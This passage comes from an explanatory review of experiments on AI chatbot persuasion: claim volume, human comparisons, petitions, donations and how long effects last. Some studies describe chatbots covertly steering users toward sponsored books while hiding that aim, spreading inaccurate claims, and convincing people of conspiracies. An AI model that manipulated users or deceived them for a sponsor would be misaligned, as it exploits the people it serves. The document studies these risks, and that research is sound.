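| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (GPT-4o, March 2025), −10 and −14 (GPT-4.5) |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 | – |

Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single 200-word messages by the same model. But seven replies usually contain more than 200 words, so the extra text may explain part of this advantage.

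Larger models were more persuasive, at least when the team gave them all the same later training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size made no clear difference. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, though the two are thought to be the same size. The team estimated that a model would need more than a hundred times as much computing power to gain that much from size alone. OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything it changed between the versions, so the comparison shows that later training can matter a lot, but not which part of that training made the difference.

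The team also trained models to persuade. It used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's view. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large AI company. The method added only about 0.6 points to large AI companies' own models, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

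The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. Chatbots told to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

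To measure accuracy, the team used GPT-4o to identify claims that could be fact-checked and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate them. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive conversations. The team used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained about 22 claims each, compared with 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. They therefore had roughly six or seven inaccurate claims each, instead of about one.

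### The argument from volume

The pattern in these results suggested that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that idea in their 2026 experiments with debaters and other human persuaders. Their argument has five premises:

1. An AI can write far more in a conversation than a person can.
2. Without this advantage, it persuades no better than the best human group.
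3. The extra text contains extra factual claims.
4. Persuaders who make more claims have a larger effect.
5. At a given number of claims, it makes little difference whether the persuader is an AI or a person.

If all five are true, the AI's lead comes largely from the number of claims it makes.

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a message of that length would take more than eight minutes.

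For the second, the team ran a version of the AI with limited throughput, which is how much text a persuader produces in a given time. The software held back each reply for about 92 seconds and aimed for 51 words. Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target every day with the formula

new target = (goal − *p* × average so far) / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the replies averaged 60 words after 40% of the sample, for example, the new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The replies ended up averaging 55 words.

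The limited AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). It tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). People talked to the limited and unlimited AIs for about the same number of turns, so people leaving early doesn't explain why the limited one did worse.

The limits also cut the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, which supports the third premise. Participants rated the limited AI nearly 12 points lower out of 100 on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it. They rated it only 6 or 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

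For the fourth premise, the team plotted the persuasive effect of 13 conditions (human groups and AI versions) against the logarithm of each condition's average number of claims. On this scale, going from 3 claims to 12 counts as much as going from 12 to 48. A straight line fitted to the 13 points accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89).

The evidence for the fifth comes from a regression that predicted people's final views from the number of claims and whether the persuader was an AI or a person. After controlling for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders differed by 0.9 points when the limited AI was excluded from the analysis, and by 1.4 points in the opposite direction when it was included. Neither difference could be clearly distinguished from zero, although the second came close (−0.1 to 3.0).

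### Problems with the argument

The limits changed several things at once, including length, delay and the number of claims. If Marta asks whether her rent increase is lawful, a chatbot with 300 words can cite the rule, explain how it applies to her lease, address her worry about the landlord and tell her how to file. With 51 words, it has to leave out most of that, and the explanation may have mattered more than the facts.

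Hackenburg and colleagues have two replies, which help but don't settle the matter. First, the ratings that fell most were the two about information, though participants may also rate an argument as weak because it lacks an explanation. Second, when they put the number of words and the number of claims into the same analysis, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. But longer messages tend to contain more claims, which makes the two hard to separate.

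This strong conclusion rests on only 13 conditions, but chance is probably not the main problem. If the conditions were independent draws from a larger set, a 95% interval for R² would run from roughly 0.67 to 0.97. The fit was also about as close among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone, and the conclusion held when the team added the canvassers and three more AI models. The fit among the human groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first two studies had only four of them, and four points would fit this closely by chance about 6% of the time.

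A more serious problem is that nobody randomly varied the number of claims on its own. Debaters make more claims than laypeople, but they also have more practice, more preparation and probably better judgement about what to say. The 2025 experiments come closer to a proper test because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the prompts at random. In those experiments, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But a prompt that asks for facts instead of stories also changes the tone and structure of a reply. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but it was very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

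The tie is also hard to explain by the number of claims. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made about 12. If going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI 4.2 points, then making more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters should have put it 3 or 4 points ahead of them, but they tied. The debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or because they also persuaded in ways that a count of claims doesn't capture. The number of claims may explain much of the AI's lead over people but still be a poor measure of how well people argue.

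*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* also provides evidence against the claim that more information makes any chatbot more persuasive. It reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 people in the US, about immigration and the minimum wage. Both compared an information prompt with a plain instruction to persuade, and the first used the exact information prompt from the 2025 study. On average, the information prompt made no clear difference. The table shows the increase in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side for each model in the second experiment.

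| Model | Information prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The paper concludes that the prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence is stronger for GPT, because GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive in the first experiment, dropping from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Claude and Grok gained less than 1 point in that experiment, and the standard errors in the second experiment are 2 to 5 points.

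The team then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations on the chatbot's use of ten strategies. Using more explicit sources, evidence and numbers was not associated with larger changes of view. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their representative, was associated with the largest changes, and challenging their arguments with smaller ones. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a call to someone who is already being persuaded, and to argue with someone who isn't. It may also cite more evidence to people who resist, which would hide any benefit of citing it. The paper acknowledges that the chatbot's choice of strategy may depend on how receptive the person is.

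The two sets of results may be compatible. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, a model that already makes many of them gains little from being told to make more. That could explain why the prompt had no effect on average, though not why it made GPT less persuasive. The researchers also criticise the evidence for the importance of facts from election experiments in which Lin and colleagues forbade some chatbots to use them, because such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general.

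A better experiment would hold message length and timing constant, and randomly assign the same model to make 3, 6 or 12 claims. Until someone runs it, volume is the best supported explanation for the AI's lead in the expert experiments, but it isn't proven.

### Whether speed counts as skill

With equal time and messages of equal length, the AI and the debaters did equally well. This may mean that the AI argues no better than a well-prepared debater and only writes faster. If so, the AI has no special insight into people's minds, and a person with enough time might match it. Researchers could test this by giving debaters as long as they need to write 300-word messages.

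Speed can also be seen as part of the ability to persuade. An accountant who finishes a tax return in a minute is more useful than one who needs a day, even if the returns are identical. A debater who wrote 294 words per message at her usual pace would spend more than 50 minutes writing in a six-turn conversation, and few people would wait for her. For a campaign or a voter, a persuader that can send the long answer immediately is better.

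Both readings are right, but about different questions. Researchers should compare AI with people at equal length to learn whether it changes minds in a new way, but they should keep its speed advantage in the comparison if they want to predict what happens when a campaign uses it.

Even at equal length, however, the claim that the AI "merely writes faster" fits only the comparison with coached debaters, who had practised against this AI. Random laypeople trailed the unlimited AI by 8.2 points, and the limits made it 4.2 points less persuasive, so the limited version would still have been about 4 points ahead of them. Some of that gap could be due to shorter messages from the laypeople, but some is probably due to better arguments.

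### Sounding certain

Liu and colleagues, who ran the quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed with paid human persuaders, suggest that Claude persuaded partly by expressing more conviction. They counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that mark the extreme end of a scale. Relative to message length, Claude used more of them than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them.

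The team used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups a third factor accounts for. It multiplies the difference in that factor between the groups by the strength of the factor's link to the outcome. Claude's use of maximizers was 0.15 units higher than people's, and each unit was associated with 10.4 more points of compliance, so maximizers accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead.

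But Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders. When the team analysed five features of the text together, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead and word count for 4.8. The paper emphasises conviction because the estimate for word count was too uncertain to distinguish from zero (−1.4 to 10.9). The evidence is therefore firmer for maximizers, though word count may well have contributed more.

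Other findings count against conviction as the main explanation. DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. In the expert experiments, the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders but was still more persuasive. The AI's lead didn't shrink when Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for maximizers, weaker intensifiers and hedges such as "maybe".

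Conviction may matter more in a quiz, where the persuader writes a few lines about a question with one right answer and the quiz taker has little other information. Liu and colleagues call the result exploratory and note that maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of Claude's writing. None of these experiments randomly varied how certain a chatbot sounded.

### Tailoring to the person

Tailoring arguments to each individual with personal data, a common worry about chatbots, made them only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: giving the chatbot the participant's initial rating and written reasons, training models on conversations that included such information, and using that information to choose between draft replies. The training and selection also drew on details such as age, party and trust in AI. The average gain was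 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

This agrees with the corrected results of Salvi and colleagues' debates, which did not settle whether personal data helped GPT-4. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive. Personal data might still help with other subjects, or if a company had years of someone's messages instead of a short questionnaire.

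Responding to the individual may still be useful, despite the small gain from personalisation. Even a chatbot with no personal data can adapt to what someone writes. If Marta says she is worried about her landlord's reference, it can address that worry in its next reply. This kind of adaptation happened in both the personalised and the standard conversations, so comparing them can't measure its value.

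### Arguing back and AI labels

The explanations so far concern what the AI writes, but *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on what people do in reply. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. In fact, a language model wrote all the partner's replies and always argued against the participant's view.

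People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or its position was fixed. Tomaino concludes that participants saw little point in arguing with an AI and so became more open to its case. This is plausible because people who don't defend a view come up with fewer new reasons to keep it.

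Participants' belief that they were talking to an AI can't easily explain its whole lead over human experts, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI. Some must have guessed, since few people can write 294 words in under a second. Limiting the AI's length and speed made it seem more human by 7.5 points out of 100. Participants may therefore have argued more with the limited AI, which could account for part of the 4.2 points of persuasive effect it lost. Earlier evidence suggests this part is small at most, because adjusting for what people believed about their opponent in Salvi and colleagues' debates barely reduced GPT-4's advantage.

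Long, fast messages may also discourage people from arguing back, even if they never think about who wrote the messages. A person who receives six claims at once may answer only one. Reduced counter-arguing would then be a consequence of volume rather than a competing explanation for persuasion. Researchers could test this by checking transcripts to see whether people who receive longer replies raise fewer objections.

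If people argue less with an AI, labelling its messages could make them more persuasive, though governments have considered such labels as a way to encourage critical thinking. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on written messages about policies. Readers saw a message labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a person, or without a label. The messages moved views by 9.7 points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved or how accurate people thought the message was.

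Readers can't argue with a single message, so this result doesn't contradict Tomaino's, but it suggests that labels won't protect people from written AI propaganda. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes more mixed results. In one experiment it covers, people judged arguments labelled as an AI's less persuasive than identical ones labelled as a person's, though these judgments don't measure how much the arguments changed people's views.

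### Whether the claims need to be true

If chatbots persuade with facts, it matters whether people can tell true claims from false ones. Participants in the expert experiments mostly couldn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

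Errors in the automated fact-checking could have weakened the observed correlation of 0.05, but they can't account for how small it is. Even if both measures had a reliability of only 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.05 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10. Participants had no particular reason to look anything up, and most people don't know the statistics on British housing or transport by heart.

These are associations, so they don't show that a false claim would persuade as well as a true one in its place. In a more direct test, part of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test had little chance of finding a difference in either direction. Falsehoods may be a by-product of asking a model for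 more facts than it has, rather than a cause of its persuasiveness.

Truth matters when people know something about the subject. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study, for instance, became less willing to follow Claude when it kept arguing for wrong answers. People are less protected against false claims in a political conversation with a stranger about an unfamiliar policy, because they can't compare the claims with what they already know and don't learn the right answer afterwards.

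The most worrying case is belief in conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that conversations with GPT-4 could durably reduce such beliefs. In a 2026 preprint, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and others report that chatbots can also create them. Whether conversation with an AI leads people towards the truth evidently depends a good deal on what the chatbot is instructed to argue.

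These results are also hopeful, because they suggest that voters respond to evidence, although many commentators have for years described them as tribal and immune to it. The prompt that asked for facts worked better than those that asked for stories or appeals to values, and people moved towards the side for which they had heard more reasons. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4), as one would expect if it was telling them something new. A tenant who learns five relevant facts about rent law and changes her mind is behaving sensibly. She can't check everything she hears, and in the 2025 experiments about four out of five claims were accurate.

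This defence of human reason has limits. A reasonable listener would also remember that a one-sided advocate leaves out inconvenient facts, and would look for signs that the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more, and only two fit this defence. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. The third explanation is that people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

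An experiment could help separate these explanations. One group would get three strong arguments, and another would get the same three plus nine true but irrelevant facts. If the irrelevant facts made the chatbot more persuasive, people would be responding to the appearance of evidence rather than to the evidence itself.

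## From stated views to actions and lasting effects

Most of the persuasive effects described so far are changes in how people rate their views. A tenants' union might pay for a chatbot to get tenants to file complaints, but a tenant's rating can rise from 50 to 60 without her filing one. Her rating may also fall back to 50 before the filing deadline, and most tenants will never open the chat.

### Why a change of view may not become an act

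Filing a complaint takes time and money, while giving a higher rating takes neither. Suppose that tenants file only if their willingness to contest is above 90 out of 100, and that willingness follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. About 5% of tenants would file. A chatbot that makes everyone 10 points more willing would raise that share to about 12%. If filing were easy enough that tenants did it whenever their willingness was above 50, the same chatbot would raise the share from 50% to about 66%.

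A second chatbot might leave opinions unchanged but fill in the form for people, so that they file at 80 instead of 90, which also brings the share to 12%. An experiment that recorded only opinions would put the first chatbot's effect at 10 points and the second's at zero, although both produce the same number of complaints. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing what people want, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already want.

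### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults that measured both views and actions. Participants talked to a language model for about seven minutes about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The model had instructions to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

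To be counted as signing the petition, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. The team also gave participants chances to direct money to the organisation. The table shows how much the persuasive conversation added, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
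|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points (about £0.08) | – |
| Directed charity money to this organisation rather than elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Clicks in a tedious fundraising task (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | – |

The result for clicks depends on a single petition about child poverty, and without that petition, the effect could be due to chance. The effect on signing is much more robust. The signing effect was larger in the second experiment, but that experiment also used different models, different strategies and some different petitions, so it's hard to say why.

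These are large effects for a few minutes of text. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and many had found smaller effects. The set-up probably increased the effects, though, because participants could sign straight after the conversation, during a survey they were being paid to complete. The control group had also heard very little about the cause, so part of the effect may come from simply learning about it, which people could also have done from a leaflet.

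### Whether the same methods change views and produce acts

The chatbots that changed views the most did not appear to collect the most signatures. In the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. In the second, the correlation was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

The correlations compare methods of persuasion, so they imply that a campaign that picked its chatbot by testing opinions would learn little about which one gets people to act. An individual who comes to support a petition could still be more likely to sign it. Even the result for methods is uncertain, because the correlations cover only 15 and eight methods. If the methods count as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link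 is still possible.

A direct comparison of the instructions gives firmer evidence. In the first experiment, telling the model to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other persuasive instructions. The effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the facts prompt was again among the best at changing views, but it was the worst of the eight for signing:

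| Instruction to the model | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +23.7 points |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | +21.2 points |
| Lead the person through firmer and firmer commitments | +20.6 points |
| Provide facts about the issue | +16.2 points |

A chatbot that mainly supplied facts raised signing by 16 points, so Hackenburg and colleagues go too far when they conclude that information drives changes in attitude but not in behaviour. The evidence supports the narrower claim that facts have no special advantage in getting people to sign. All eight strategies increased signing, and the difference between the best and the worst was smaller than the effect of the worst.

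Support rose mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. The team sees this as persuasion of the first group and mobilisation of the second, though the analysis was exploratory. The example of the invented tenants suggests a simpler explanation for the signatures. When the first chatbot made every tenant 10 points more willing to file, only those who had started between 80 and 90 newly filed. Even if a chatbot moves everyone equally, most of the extra actions will come from people who were already close to acting.

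Whichever explanation is right, research on attitudes may leave out the people most likely to act, because researchers often choose issues on which people's views have room to change. They do this so that a ceiling effect doesn't hide the change.

### Claude against professional fundraisers

The AI changed attitudes more than debaters and canvassers did, but it might not have the same advantage in changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the last of their experiments with human experts. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers had the same pay and prizes as in the experiment on attitudes. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

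Each of the 2,888 participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude or, in the control group, to an AI about an unrelated subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus after talking to Claude (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and 6.6 points more after talking to a canvasser (1.5 to 11.6). The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1).

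According to the paper's summary, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers (21.3 / 6.6 = 3.2). This ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-point lead, because the canvassers' effect is small and might be close to zero. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about 2 to 11 for the ratio.

Claude increased donations over the control group by three times as much as the canvassers did, but it did not collect three times as much money in total. If the control group had given a hypothetical 30p on average, people would have given 51p after talking to Claude and 37p after talking to a canvasser, so Claude would have collected 1.4 times as much. Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts. Compared with the canvassers, Claude raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points and the average gift among those who gave by about 13p.

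Participants were giving away a tiny sum that they had only just received, whereas AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36 each. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost about £23 in wages and brought in less than 7p extra. The experiment shows that Claude's advantage extends to persuading people to give away real money, though very little of it. It didn't test whether people would set up a monthly payment from their own bank account because a chatbot asked them to.

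### Short written appeals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared AI and human fundraisers using social media posts of up to 280 characters, whereas Claude had ten minutes and no word limit. In two preregistered experiments, with 658 and 642 people in the US, each participant read six posts, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Each post asked for money for a different cancer charity. Participants could divide a $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves.

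In the first experiment, students with training in behavioural science wrote the human posts. Each of their posts attracted an average of 12.7% of the bonus, compared with 14.2% for each AI post. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote the human posts and could win $10 for one of the best. Their posts averaged 10.5% each, compared with 13.3% for the AI posts. Over three posts of each kind, the AI posts attracted about half a cent more per reader in the first experiment and just under a cent more in the second.

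The charities competed for the same ten cents, and every participant saw both kinds of appeal, so the results show which posts attracted more money but not whether any made people more generous. The small lead fits the idea that AI persuades largely by writing more than people can, since all posts here were limited to 280 characters. But the smaller stake and the older model could also explain it.

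Caffier and colleagues also had some posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. In the second experiment, these posts attracted 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. In the first experiment, they had no clear advantage over generic posts. In both experiments, posts tailored to the wrong type of reader did worse than correctly tailored ones.

### Choosing a sponsored book

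People may be easier to influence when they want something but don't much mind which version they get. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 US readers of e-books to choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page and others used a chatbot that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A fifth of the books were randomly designated "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

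| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

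The detection score is the average, across all participants, of the share of books they named as promoted that actually were. Participants who noticed no bias, which was most of them, scored zero. Even when the persuasive chatbot had no instructions to hide anything, only 22% of the people who talked to it reported that it had steered them.

Instructing the chatbots to persuade had a large effect on whether people chose sponsored books, but presenting the books in a chat instead of on a search page made little difference. The chatbots followed the instruction partly by writing 67 more words about sponsored books than about others and attaching warnings and caveats to the others. These behaviors were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than praise was, although the team didn't vary them independently.

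Salvi and colleagues report that the warning and labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. The difference was 5.7 points, with an interval of about −1 to 12 calculated from the published standard errors. Labels might have helped by a useful amount or not at all. The team also tested the labels in a separate experiment two weeks later, so the two groups may not be fully comparable.

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, and the team takes this as a sign that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so many evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked. The chatbots may have steered these participants easily without convincing them of anything.

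The participants then learned which books had been sponsored and could choose again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group, it fell by about 1 point. Most people did not change their choice, but some minded how they had been led to it. Nobody in the experiment spent their own money, and people would probably think more carefully about a laptop or a pension than about a free novel.

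### How much of the effect lasts

A signature stays on a petition even if the signer loses interest the next day, but a campaign that talks to voters in September needs the effect to last until they vote in November.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand provided early evidence that the persuasive effects of talking to an AI system might last. In their 2024 experiments, as Caffier and colleagues summarise them, personalised conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months.

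Effects on political views have faded faster. In the 2025 experiments on British policy issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants had talked to GPT-4o. Bailey and Torres describe the shifts in that study and in the 2025 election research as durable. That is fair if "durable" means that some of the effect remained, but a reader could easily take it to mean that most of it did.

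Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people in the US to talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state. The researchers then waited five weeks before following up.

The experiments with human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 of them rated their views on the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

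| Persuader | Time since then | Effect at once | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, British policy issues | 1 month | – | – | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, college fees | 5 weeks | 0.36 (5-point scale) | 0.21 | 57% |
| Video of a teacher, college fees | 5 weeks | 0.35 (5-point scale) | 0.20 | 56% |
| AI in the expert experiments | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
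| Humans in the expert experiments | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The share of the effect that lasted depends on how the effect is measured. The 57% for Claude comes from the average of three questions about immigrants and college costs. On one of those questions, Chen and colleagues also measured the increase in the percentage of people who agreed to any degree. That increase fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so 38% of it remained.

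The figures don't fit a steady rate of decay. If an effect shrank by the same proportion every month and 14% remained after ten months, more than 80% would remain after one, but the follow-ups at around a month found much less. Perhaps most of the change fades within weeks and a small remainder lasts, but the experiments used different models, issues and people, so this is only a guess. To measure how the effect fades, researchers would have to survey the same participants several times.

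In the September follow-up, the AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The interval for the human persuaders ran from −1.1 to 1.9, so their effect may have disappeared. The AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). These results don't establish that AI persuasion fades more slowly, because the intervals allow for either side having kept up to about a quarter of its original effect.

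Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, but they used the same statistical models as in the preregistered experiments, which limited their freedom to search for a favourable result. Still, the lower end of the AI's interval is so close to zero that a few different choices, such as whom to include, might have pushed it below zero. Close to a third of the participants also did not return, though the lead remained when the team accounted for this.

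About four and a half months later, the people who had been asked to donate received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Although the earlier conversation had raised money at the time, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0).

### Attention as the limit

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part for money. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. The average effect is reach multiplied by persuasiveness, so the union's chatbot, which 3% of tenants opened, moved the average tenant by only 0.3 points. Making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would raise this to 0.45 points, while getting 30% of tenants to open it would raise it to 3 points.

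Persuasiveness and reach are multiplied together, so neither is the limit by itself, and Simon's argument depends on which varies more. Reach seems to vary more. The best persuaders in the expert experiments were about three times as persuasive as the worst, whereas one post may reach a dozen people and another several million.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure both factors. In their first experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video had about the same effect. In a second, with 5,267 people and three political issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and did slightly worse on one measure. The team then bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's owner, to see what it would cost to get people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations for $199.74.

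The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of changing that person's view. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the chatbot. With an effect of 5 percentage points after five weeks, the cost per persuaded voter was $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
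| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the research platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of one assumption. The video and the chatbot had the same 5-point effect in the experiment, but the team cut the video's effect to 1% of that for YouTube, where nobody pays people to watch closely, and left the chatbot's unchanged. That 1% was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, and the median was 14%. If the video kept 14% of its effect, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14%, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

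Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and note that people who came through Meta engaged with it less than those from Prolific. Their "persuaded voter" is just someone who agrees with a statement about college fees five weeks later. The estimates are too uncertain to show which method is cheaper. The trial is more useful as a measure of reach. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

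The finding that chatbots and advertisements are about equally persuasive may be out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* concludes that newer models change political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements do. This increases the effect on each person who talks to a chatbot, but not the number of people who click on an advertisement for one.

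### Audiences that chatbots already have

Simon's argument is strong for a campaign that has to recruit its audience, but weaker for a company whose chatbot people already open every day. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Earlier experiments found that such conversations can shift views even when nobody has told the model to persuade. The shopping experiment suggests how a sponsor could use that audience. Participants asked the chatbot for help finding a book, so it didn't have to compete for their attention. According to Salvi and colleagues, large companies are already trying out sponsored content in their AI products.

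Frequent use might also make up for the fading of each conversation's effect. Suppose a user has a political conversation every month, each one moves her by 10 points, and 40% of any effect is left a month later. After many months she would be about 17 points from where she started just after each conversation, and about 7 points just before the next. This is true only if later conversations move her as much as the first. They may move her less if she has heard the arguments before or has begun to notice which way the chatbot leans, as people in the quiz experiment may have done with Claude.

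None of these studies followed people through repeated political conversations over months. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on this, and for experiments on higher-stakes actions such as voting, making large or regular donations, and getting vaccinated. People do report, weeks later, that they followed chatbots' personal advice, but these are self-reports about advice they had asked for.

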